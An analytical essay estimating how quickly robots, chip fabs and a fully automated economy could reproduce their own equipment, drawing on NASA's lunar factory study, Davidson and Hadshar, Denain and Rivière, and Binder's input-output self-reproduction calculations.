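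SK Hynix had money for new plants. In August its board approved 54.3 trillion won (about $38 billion) of investment through 2031, nearly two-thirds of it for the second phase of construction at its fabs in South Korea. Chey Tae-won, who chairs its parent group, had said in March that the industry's supply of wafers was more than 20% short of demand and that adding more would take at least four to five years. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* also lists new plants from Samsung and Micron that will not start up until about 2028.

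Getting a new fab running takes four to five years, much longer than the year or two needed to construct one in Asia, because companies also have to find a site with enough water and power, order equipment from busy suppliers, and bring the line up to a good yield. Robots could shorten some of these stages directly. Others would get shorter only if robots had already expanded the power grid and the equipment makers' capacity.

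The supply of memory for AI has grown partly at the expense of other products, because manufacturers have shifted production towards HBM. In February, the research firm Gartner forecast that memory and storage prices would rise by 130% during 2026 and that personal computer shipments would fall by about 10%. Shifting production adds no capacity, so it can keep AI supplied only for a while.

TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices* describes a South Korean government plan, in which Samsung and SK Hynix are also taking part, to double the country's memory production within five years. Production would grow by about 15% a year, half the rate that defines explosive growth, even with state support in one of the world's most profitable industries.

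SK Hynix gains from the belief that memory will stay scarce, because worried customers sign long contracts and accept high prices. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), such contracts cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The bank UBS more cautiously expects the main type of memory to be undersupplied until at least the second quarter of 2028.

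Besides the delays from construction and equipment, companies build later and less than they physically could when they fear a glut. Memory makers have often expanded in good years and then lost money when prices collapsed, and some investors worry that the South Korean plan will repeat the mistake. Long contracts reduce the fear of a glut, so they may bring some new capacity forward even if every fab still takes as many people and months to build.

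## Robots that build robots

A robot factory cannot copy itself alone, because it needs motors, gears, batteries and chips from other plants, which in turn need steel, copper wire and machine tools. Forethought's Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a whole set of factories to copy itself, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. This network includes chip fabs, mines, power stations and ball-bearing plants.

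### Closure

Closure is the share of such a network's parts that it can make itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper on lunar manufacturing, points out that full closure requires making the tools as well as the parts. A network that makes all its own gears but not the machines that cut them will stop growing when it needs another gear cutter.

Tools have parts, which may need further tools, so the list of things to make could go on for ever. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), by a team that studied the problem for NASA in 1980, gives a test for whether the list ends. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 kinds not yet on the list. The 500 additions require another 250, and so on, until the list ends at 2,000. With an average of 0.9 it ends at 10,000, and with an average of 1 or more it never ends. Today's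 industrial economy passes the test, because existing machines, with people to run them, make all the machines there are. The team did not know how small a network of machines could be and still pass.

Closure is easy to overstate if we ignore what the surroundings provide. The team imagined a row of finished robots, each lacking only a fuse. A working robot that plugs a fuse into its neighbour has in some sense reproduced, but only because someone else had already built the rest of the neighbour.

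A network also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough, which the chip industry cannot now do with memory.

### NASA's lunar factory

The team's main design was a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed". Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would extract useful elements from it, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them under a canopy of solar cells. After a year of unpacking, the seed would produce 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

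How fast the factories multiplied would depend on how they shared the work. If each one built only its own replica, there would be 512 after ten working years. If every finished factory helped with whichever replica came next, there would be 12,367, because new equipment would start contributing sooner. The number of factories would then double about every eight months instead of every twelve. (The team's table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night.)

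People often cite the study for its estimate that a space factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needs. That estimate came from earlier work on factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. The remaining 4% to 10% would be "vitamin parts" from Earth, which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. These parts are light and hard to make, so sending them by rocket would make sense.

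Even a small dependence on imports can limit growth. At 96% closure, each 100-ton replica needs four tons from Earth, so 512 factories each copying themselves once a year need about 2,000 tons a year. If rockets could deliver only four tons a year, the Moon would gain one factory a year however many it already had, and growth would be linear instead of exponential.

The design did include electronics. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the study, describe a fabrication section that would make electronic components as well as metal and basalt parts. But their account of how the section would work describes casting robots and laser cutters without explaining how electronics would be made. The study also allowed only a few tons of equipment for making electronics, far less than a modern fab needs. Freitas and Zachary call their figures crude estimates and the design a proof of principle,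 which is fair, but the design does not show that a small network could make advanced chips.

The chip production loop must make its own chips rather than import them as vitamin parts. Chips account for so little of a robot's mass that a network importing all of them could still reach closure above 99% by mass, but it would grow only as fast as the outside fabs that supplied it.

A factory can also import control. NASA's summary of the work, *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), describes the lunar factory as remotely controlled, so people on Earth would supply part of what it needed to reproduce. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the test of whether AI systems could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI is close to passing this test, while Lee, a journalist, thinks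 it may never pass.

### From directed workers to robot factories

A fast industrial expansion could begin before full closure. Davidson and Hadshar divide it into three stages, starting with human labour directed by AI. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them as they worked, and the same system could reorganise a factory or coordinate a large building project.

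Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold. AI advice would make the average worker about twice as productive, close to the level of today's best workers. Better management would bring the average firm up to the level of the best firms, for a further threefold gain. The number of manual workers would double as people who lost office jobs to AI moved into manual work. Together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which they round down to ten.

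The estimate assumes that all these workers would have enough equipment. If the stock of machines stayed the same and labour had its usual exponent of 0.7, a fourfold increase in effective labour would raise output only 2.6-fold. With the threefold gain from management, the total would be about eightfold. Even that seems high, because some of the best firms may owe their lead to customers or locations that others cannot copy. A much smaller gain would still matter, because the extra output could be used to build the first large robot factories.

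In the next stage, robots and other machines take over physical work until the network needs no people. Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoid because factories already have equipment designed for people. They expect later robots to take whatever shape suits the job.

In the last stage, nanotechnology, very small machines build things with great precision. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill now call the second and third stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing", and discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

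The argument for such speeds rests partly on biology. Fruit flies have brains and can move, and in good conditions their population doubles in days. But they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, so they are a little like the robot with the fuse.

Davidson and Hadshar also extrapolate from experience curves. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times the number built by 2025. On their middle assumption, production on that scale would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. On their most aggressive assumption, the doubling time would fall below a second. No factory could work that fast, which is a good reason to distrust the method so far outside the data.

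### The first doubling

To estimate how fast a robot population could double at the start, Davidson and Hadshar first compare what American manufacturing produces with the equipment it uses. In 2022 the sector had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, meaning sales minus purchases from other firms. (Their page says "billion" instead of "trillion", which cannot be right for an economy that produces more than $20 trillion a year, but the error does not affect the ratio.) If all that value took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturing would replace its entire capital stock in 2.1 years.

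Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate to reflect that labour accounts for roughly half the cost of producing equipment and that robots would not be free. But automated factories could run day and night, which they expect to outweigh the cost of the robots. They add that very capable AI managers and workers might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to about a year or less.

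Most of the improvement from two years to one comes from this last adjustment, which is the least certain. But the calculation is conservative in assuming that new equipment produces nothing until the whole stock has doubled. If new equipment starts work at once, as in NASA's faster case, the doubling time is 0.693 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. Allowing for wear of 10% a year raises it to 1.8 years. The data therefore support a doubling time between one and two years even without better management, provided the cost of robots and the gain from longer hours roughly cancel out.

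Manufacturing is only part of the network. Its factories also need electricity, ore and transport, and the industries that supply these must expand their own capital. An estimate for the whole network therefore needs data on what every industry buys from every other. Binder uses such data to calculate the economy's self-reproduction rate.

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would earn enough in five months to buy another.

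This is too fast, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Manufacturers spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot population had to double every year, the industry would need to build factories so quickly that the price of each robot would include about ten times as much of the factory cost as it does now.

The size of this correction depends on how much of the robot's price is really factory cost. If T is the doubling time in years and f is that share, a robot's earnings cover its full cost when:

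$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + 10f / T)

| Share of the robot's price that pays for factories | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 30% | 15 months |
| All | 24 months |

After this correction, Davidson and Hadshar settle on a doubling time of one to two years. They also allow for the expense of building quickly, since a five-month doubling would require building new factories within weeks rather than the usual one or two years. Finally, they halve the result because they assume half the cost of making a robot today is human thinking that AI could do cheaply.

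That brings their estimate back to about a year or less, but they put less weight on this method than on the manufacturing data. The main text gives about a year, but the appendix ends with a more cautious range of "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for the first doubling, because the last doubling of the world's robots took six years, and halving the cost to account for AI thinking counts a saving that may not speed up construction.

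### Why payback times differ

Binder gives a much shorter payback time of six weeks. His earlier series, *The AI industrial explosion*, sets out the full calculation, which assumes that a robot costs $30,000 to make and replaces labour worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year.

| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the worker it replaces | $40,000 a year | $30 an hour |
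| Allowance for longer hours | 3 times | About 4.4 times |
| Allowance for higher productivity | 2 times | None |
| Value of the robot's work | $240,000 a year | $263,000 a year |
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks |

The two calculations use different methods but reach nearly the same value for a robot's work, so almost all the difference in payback time comes from the robot's price. With a $30,000 robot, Davidson and Hadshar's method would also give a payback time of six and a half weeks. Running costs matter less. A $100,000 robot that did five times the work of a $50,000 employee and cost $25,000 a year in electricity, computing and repairs would still pay for itself in a little over five months.

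It is hard to say which price is right. In his series, Binder estimated that current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he argues that they use much the same parts as cars and should cost tens of thousands if made in similar numbers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Neither figure is the price of a machine that can do a factory worker's job. A reasonable guess for the price under mass production is $30,000, but the first capable robots would probably cost more.

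Binder's payback time of six weeks also counts only the cost of the robot's body. He prices an eight-chip server and its supporting data-centre equipment at $425,000, and on his central estimate of the brain's computing power, one server could control about 30 robots. This adds about $14,000 per robot and lengthens the payback time to nearly nine weeks. If the body and the computing both cost ten times as much, the payback time would be about 20 months.

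A short payback time reflects the return on the first robots, which can use existing factories and sell their work at today's wages. That return would fall as robots ran short of machines to operate, so the economy might not double as quickly as the first robots pay for themselves. Binder finds that even if labour were free, growth would still depend on how fast the economy could add other equipment.

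The average American worker produces about $110,000 a year using $390,000 of buildings and equipment. If a robot took over the job and produced 4.4 times as much by running the same equipment around the clock, a rough calculation suggests that the buildings, equipment, computing and a $30,000 robot body would together pay for themselves in about 11 months. With a $100,000 body, they would take about 12. The more expensive robot alone would take more than three times as long to pay for itself as the cheaper one, but including the rest of the workplace removes nearly all the difference. If longer hours only doubled output, because much of the equipment was already busy or of no use at night, the payback time would be about two years with either body.

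### How many robots industry could make

All these calculations assume that robots can already do the work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, ask how quickly ordinary human-run industry could make robots if robots' abilities suddenly improved. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, because they expect such robots to matter only once many are at work.

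*Robots Building Chip Factories* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. It says this trend is unlikely to be a reliable guide, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, with production doubling every ten months. They made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, a much older product whose production takes about eight years to double.

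Denain and Rivière use wartime production to estimate how a surge in demand might change these trends. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before mobilisation for the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar change would shorten the doubling time to five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for more established types.

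It is unclear whether robot production would grow faster or slower than production does in wartime. A government at war can order car factories to make tanks, as several did. But demand for a machine that could replace most manual workers might be far larger than any wartime order, and unlike demand for tanks, it would not disappear when a war ended.

New factories would take time to build in either case. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if cost is not a constraint. A new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take only six to ten months.

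Labour seems a smaller obstacle, at least on Denain and Rivière's figures. They calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. They base the estimate for running the factories on battery and car plants. An estimate based on RoboFab, the humanoid factory of the American company Agility, would be much higher. Agility plans to employ 500 people there, and Denain and Rivière expect the factory to make about 6,000 robots a year at full capacity. At 12 robots per worker, making 10 million would take more than 800,000 workers. Larger factories would need fewer people per robot, as they point out, but the gap is wide enough that staffing could be a problem in the first years.

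Capable robots, which Denain and Rivière set aside, could fill that gap sooner than their exclusion might suggest. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, manufacturers make about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. If each could do the work of four people by running day and night, one year's output could replace all 800,000 assembly workers. Robots would then do all the final assembly, but would still depend on other factories for their parts.

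### The gears in the joints

High-precision reducers are the part most likely to run short. These gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid typically has between 20 and 40 of them. In Denain and Rivière's standard design, six are planetary reducers, which carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids. Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit, because the world makes 2 million a year and each robot uses four.

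The limit assumes that robot makers buy every suitable reducer in the world, including those that now go into other machines. It could also fall if robots had more elaborate hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other robot makers adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots. But many warehouse and light manufacturing jobs don't need such hands, and good control software can make up for simple grippers.

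Half a million is still about 30 times the output of 2025, and reducers are much easier to make than chips. They require accuracy to micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need a cleanroom. Denain and Rivière expect supply to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. They think supply could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

They combine these constraints in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. The last column below shows how fast production would have to grow from 200,000 a year to reach each level.

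| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable | 9–12 months |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if reducer supply grows quickly | 6–8 months |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | Under 6 months |

Binder's model of the transition gives a somewhat higher figure, with robot production reaching tens of millions within a few years. Even at 10 million robots a year, it would take 25 years to match a billion manual workers if each robot replaced four people.

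Production in this scenario doubles faster than the number of Davidson and Hadshar's self-copying robots, even though people do the building. The two results are compatible because the robot industry would start very small and could take steel, machine tools and factory space from carmakers and other industries instead of making its own. Once making robots used a large share of the world's industrial output, the number of robots could grow only about as fast as the whole network of industries that supply them, including the slowest.

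### Robots at work today

Denain and Rivière judge that most humanoids on sale cannot yet do much useful work. Progress in control has been more encouraging. Binder notes that AI systems trained on recordings of people operating robots remotely can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks show that robots are becoming more adaptable, but factory robots must also be fast and reliable over thousands of repetitions. The small number of humanoids at Foxconn and Samsung's plans for its fabs are early signs of interest from manufacturers, but they provide little evidence of speed or reliability.

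Robot arms have a far longer record. They do repetitive work in car and electronics plants, and some help make other robots. The Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant for this purpose in 1980, according to Freitas and Zachary. The company expected robots to make about $70 million of robots and other equipment in the first year, with 100 people supervising them. Within five years it hoped for $300 million with 200 people, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would have needed.

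Freitas and Zachary predicted that robots made by robots would be cheaper, and that lower prices would increase demand and lead to more automation. More than four decades later, robot arm production takes eight years to double. Robots do some of the work in robot factories, but people still do much of the work elsewhere in the supply network, and an arm that needs costly programming for each new task has a limited market. General-purpose robots could remove both obstacles if they can work for suppliers as well as on the final assembly line.

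## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its equipment

The industries that supply robot factories also depend on one another. A steel mill runs on electricity and a power station contains a lot of steel, so neither industry can expand far without the other.

### What industries buy from one another

Input-output tables record how much each industry buys from all the others. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists how many dollars of ore, electricity and machining go into each dollar of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly American industry could return to making weapons.

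The US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. This takes so long that the latest tables describe 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The entries are in dollars, but the categories are narrow enough that dollar amounts track physical quantities, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, fairly closely.

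The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the self-reproduction rate, which is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The rate measures growth in physical output. Binder does not convert it into gross domestic product, because full automation would drastically change the prices that statisticians use to add different goods together. His rates are therefore not directly comparable with the 30% threshold for explosive growth, which applies to gross world product.

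### An economy with two goods

In this example, the economy makes only machines and chips and needs no human workers. The table shows how much equipment a factory must have in place to make one unit of each good per year. For now, we assume that nothing wears out and production uses up no materials.

| To make one unit a year | Machines installed | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.8 | 0.2 |
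| Chips | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose this economy makes 100 units of machines and 100 units of chips a year. That requires 230 units of machines (80 to make machines and 150 to make chips) and 50 units of chips to be installed. A year's output of machines is only 43% of the machines installed, so if both industries expand equally, the economy can grow at a rate of at most 0.43 a year and makes far more chips than it can install.

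The economy grows fastest when it makes the two goods in proportions that leave no surplus of either. If it makes r units of chips for each unit of machines, the stocks of both grow at the same rate when:

1 / (0.8 + 1.5r) = r / (0.2 + 0.3r)

The solution is r = 0.235. To produce 100 units of machines and 23.5 of chips a year, the economy needs about 115 units of machines and 27 of chips installed. Annual output of each is 87% of its installed stock, so the self-reproduction rate is about 0.87 a year. New equipment starts producing at once, so this rate compounds continuously and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.87, or 0.80 years.

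Now suppose that each unit of chips takes twice as much equipment of both kinds to make. The self-reproduction rate falls to about 0.68 and the doubling time rises to 1.03 years. Growth slows by less than a quarter because most of the economy's equipment makes machines, and making machines takes no more equipment than before.

Wear and materials slow growth further. If a fifth of each good's output goes into making other goods and a tenth of all equipment wears out each year, the original rate of 0.87 falls to 0.59 (0.87 × 0.8 − 0.10). The general rule for every good, if people consume nothing, is:

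output = materials used up + replacement of worn equipment + g × equipment installed

With hundreds of goods, a computer finds the one mix of industries in which every industry grows at the same rate g and g is as high as possible.

Production methods stay fixed, so returns to scale are constant. A self-reproduction rate can therefore indicate how fast the economy could grow, but not whether growth would accelerate.

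### The calculation for the United States

*The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to 398 American industries. Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that sells computing. The original industries keep their 2017 methods, except that machines do the work people did.

If that work cost nothing, the self-reproduction rate would be 0.61 a year and the economy would double in 1.1 years. The United States produces only 29 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital, less than half that rate, but much of its $70 trillion of capital is housing, which factories don't need. Binder counts about $34 trillion, including the public roads and water systems that industry uses, which puts output closer to 60 cents per dollar of capital. Wear lowers the growth rate, but concentrating on the industries that make equipment raises it.

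Binder's approach also avoids the main weakness in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, in which each AI worker could work with only $6,400 of equipment. He assumes instead that a steel mill with free labour needs the same amount of equipment per tonne as it does now. Under this assumption, physical output still grows by more than 80% a year, so very fast growth does not depend on replacing equipment with cheap labour.

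Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four manual workers earning $70,000 a year each, and that a $425,000 server provides the thinking for about 130 workers. The equipment to replace a manual worker therefore costs only about 15 cents per dollar of annual wages. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the self-reproduction rate from 0.61 to 0.56.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls by about two-fifths, to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. In his later article, Binder claims that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That is hard to reconcile with a fall of this size, though the economy would still grow very quickly.

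Longer operating hours change the rate more than the central estimate of labour costs does. Many American plants stand idle at night and at weekends. If they ran around the clock, stopping only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, the rate would rise from 0.56 to 0.79. A plant that never stopped is a theoretical maximum. The table adds the remaining adjustments one at a time.

| Self-reproduction rate per year | Today's hours | Around the clock, with stops | Every hour of the week |
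|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New equipment takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Binder expects an economy run by robots to fall between the last two columns. With all the adjustments applied, that gives a self-reproduction rate of 0.59 to 0.95, or a doubling time of 1.2 years to nine months. At today's operating hours, the doubling time would be about a year and a half.

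The extra equipment for mining and fuel allows for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. Binder assumes an average delay of one month before equipment becomes useful, and six months for buildings. Builders install some of the materials only shortly before a factory opens, so the average delay is about half the construction time. Six months therefore corresponds to about a year of construction, close to what a fab takes in Taiwan. Binder thinks robots could build a factory in three to six months, so this assumption is cautious by his own standards. An average delay of two years for buildings would cut the around-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.49, even if all other equipment started work immediately.

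Wear might be somewhat higher than Binder assumes, because he gives a machine that runs all night the same lifespan as one that runs eight hours a day. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with machines running around the clock and 9 points lower at the theoretical maximum. The official figures for wear partly offset this error, because they also count equipment that firms scrap when something better is available, which would not happen in an economy with fixed methods.

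The top of the range looks less reliable than the bottom. Binder assumes that mines currently operate 46 hours a week, but this figure comes from employment statistics that measure how long an average employee works. A mine with several shifts operates much longer, so it would gain less from running continuously than the 46-hour figure implies.

Binder's data on equipment are also less detailed than his data on materials, which cover each of the 398 industries separately. Official statistics report how much equipment industries own for only about 70 broader groups, so he gives every industry the average for its group. As a result, a chip fab appears to need no more equipment per dollar of sales than other electronics plants do.

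Binder also calculated free-labour rates for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. The results were broadly similar, except for Ireland and the United Kingdom, where he distrusts the data. For the United States, these tables gave 0.54 instead of 0.61, because broader categories hide some of the fastest-growing industries. He could not find reliable data for China, an important gap because so much of the world's manufacturing is there. He would expect a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

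Binder has revised the results once, in May 2026, when he modelled the robot and computing industries more realistically and the growth rates fell moderately. He also says the appendices, which he wrote with heavy help from an AI model, are less polished than the main text. The long list of adjustments is therefore useful because it shows that no single error of plausible size would turn a doubling time of about a year into one of decades.

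### What people consume

An economy cannot reinvest everything, because people consume some of its output. If s is the share left for expansion once the economy has replaced worn equipment, and G is the self-reproduction rate, then:

growth rate = s × G

An economy that reinvests half of this net output doubles in about 28 months at a self-reproduction rate of 0.59, and in under 18 months at 0.95. Binder gives 20 months, which implies a self-reproduction rate of about 0.83. Living standards could still rise, because the supply of consumer goods would double as often as the number of factories.

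To grow by 30% a year, a fully automated economy would have to put 28% to 44% of its net output into expansion. Today less than a tenth is left after consumption and the replacement of worn equipment. If the automated economy put a tenth into expansion, it would grow by only 6% to 10% a year. *The AI industrial explosion* argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. They might instead be predicting that people will keep consuming most of what the economy makes.

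Higher returns would give people a reason to save more. To estimate how much, Binder uses a standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The growth rate the planner chooses is:

growth rate = (G − ρ) / η

The discount rate ρ measures how much less the planner values consumption for each year it is delayed, partly because a disaster might prevent anyone from enjoying it. The parameter η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Binder cites a survey of more than 200 economists in which the most common answer for η was 1 and the average was 1.35.

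Binder's illustrative results match a discount rate of about 10% and an η of about 1.5. With these values, a self-reproduction rate of 0.59 leads to actual growth of 0.32 a year, a doubling time of about 2.2 years. A rate of 0.95 leads to growth of 0.57 a year, a doubling time of about 1.2 years. A 10% discount rate is high, but Binder argues that an economy changing this quickly might be dangerous. With a 2% discount rate, the lower growth figure would be about 0.38 instead of 0.32.

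A single planner may be a poor guide to what competing countries and companies would do. Suppose two countries start out equal, with a self-reproduction rate of 0.80. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will have more than twice the other's output after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would find it hard to let that happen, and Binder expects such rivalry to push saving up. This seems plausible for countries in an arms race. It is less clear that voters or shareholders elsewhere would accept years of restrained consumption while output multiplied.

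### Getting there from today's economy

The self-reproduction rate applies only once an economy has the right mix of industries, and today's American economy is far from that mix. The table shows the main industries that would have to expand, with labour priced at Binder's central estimates.

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
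| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries make up about a tenth of output now but would make up more than three-fifths. Machinery's share would have to increase 16-fold. Robots and data centres together would account for less than 2%. These shares are only a rough guide because they are in current dollars, and prices would change as the economy did.

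Binder modelled the change with 71 broader industries, because the full set would take too long to compute. In the model, a planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and where new equipment goes, while keeping everyone's consumption at least at today's level. Economists have proved that if the planner looks far enough ahead, the best strategy hardly depends on what people eventually want. Whether the goal is electricity or shoes, the planner should first build up the industries that reproduce fastest and switch to the final product near the end. This result is called the turnpike theorem, after the detour a driver makes to reach a motorway.

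Machinery and metals double within months in the model, because the economy can divert resources to them from much larger industries. Utilities (electricity, gas and water) take the longest to double of the industries that growth requires, because they are already large and new power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder uses their output to measure the economy's size, since every other industry needs energy.

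The next table gives his results with plants running around the clock. The investment shares here include replacing worn equipment. The lag is the average time before new equipment starts work.

| Share of output invested | Lag | First doubling of utilities | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
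| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Binder summarises these results by saying that electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Investing more than about 70% of output would not make the first doubling happen sooner, because the industries that make equipment could not expand any faster.

Growth appears to accelerate here only because the economy is changing its mix of industries. Once machinery and metals are large enough, each later doubling takes about the same time, as in any economy with fixed production methods. Someone who saw only the first two doublings could easily mistake this for the start of hyperbolic growth. The acceleration would last only if technology also improved, which Binder's model excludes.

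Starting with less money delays the process surprisingly little. In a simpler model, Binder imagines investors building a separate automated economy next to the existing one. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% of national output each year, and in about twelve if they invest only 0.1%. The second investment is 130 times smaller, but the automated economy doubles about once a year, so seven extra doublings make up the difference.

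Converting existing buildings and equipment helps even less. Most of this capital either produces things people still need or is housing and shops, which are no use for making steel. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of its value, the first doubling of utilities would come only a few months sooner.

The early years might not feel like a time of plenty for most people. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, because investors will outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in them until robots took over.

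All these dates rest on the assumption that a planner always knows which industry to expand next. Real investors would have to guess, and some would build factories whose suppliers were not ready. When Vasco Grilo shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026), on an online forum, he commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. This is fair, because the tables can rule out the idea that factories are inherently too slow to copy themselves, but they cannot show that anyone would organise the economy to do it or that AI will be able to do the work.

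### Methods suited to cheap labour

Companies in 2017 chose their methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In a fully automated economy growing at 70% a year, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the current wage. Keeping a dollar invested in equipment would cost far more than it did in 2017, because the same dollar invested elsewhere would grow by 70 cents in a year.

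An older steel mill might employ many workers, while a newer one has replaced most of them with equipment. Today, owning equipment might cost 15% of its price each year, with 5% for interest and 10% for wear. After full automation, it would cost 80% a year, with 70% replacing the 5% for interest.

| Per tonne of steel a year | Newer mill | Older mill |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed | $1,000 | $500 |
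| Wages at today's rates | $50 | $250 |
| Yearly cost today | $200 | $325 |
| Yearly cost after full automation | $804 | $420 |

The newer mill is cheaper today, but the older one would be much cheaper in the automated economy. It could make twice as much steel with the same value of equipment, and robots would do the extra work for little money. The dollar figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies wherever companies have used equipment to save labour.

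To test how much older methods could help, Binder combined American tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Across at least some of those years, 97 goods, such as aluminium and electricity, were similar enough to compare. He used a computer to choose the best year's methods for making each one. A 1972 aluminium smelter could run on electricity generated with another year's methods, but its buildings and business services had to come from 1972 too, because those have changed too much for a fair comparison. Robots and computing always came from the 2017 economy. The best methods were usually the oldest ones for heavy industry and those from 1987 for most machinery.

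Binder also considered four changes to the 2017 methods:

- Factories without people need no offices, locker rooms or payroll departments, and their vehicles need no driver's cab.
- AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. The plants at the 90th percentile get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average, but Binder treats only a third of the spread as a gap that AI could close.
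- Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine's later decades are worth almost nothing.
- Industries could use more robot labour and less equipment, as in the example of the steel mills.

Binder gives each industry its own lags in these estimates. He assumes that AI eliminates permitting time and that robots match the fastest construction speeds achieved so far.

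| Methods | Self-reproduction rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without equipment and services that only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| With all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Old methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Old methods for all 97 goods, with human needs removed, better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

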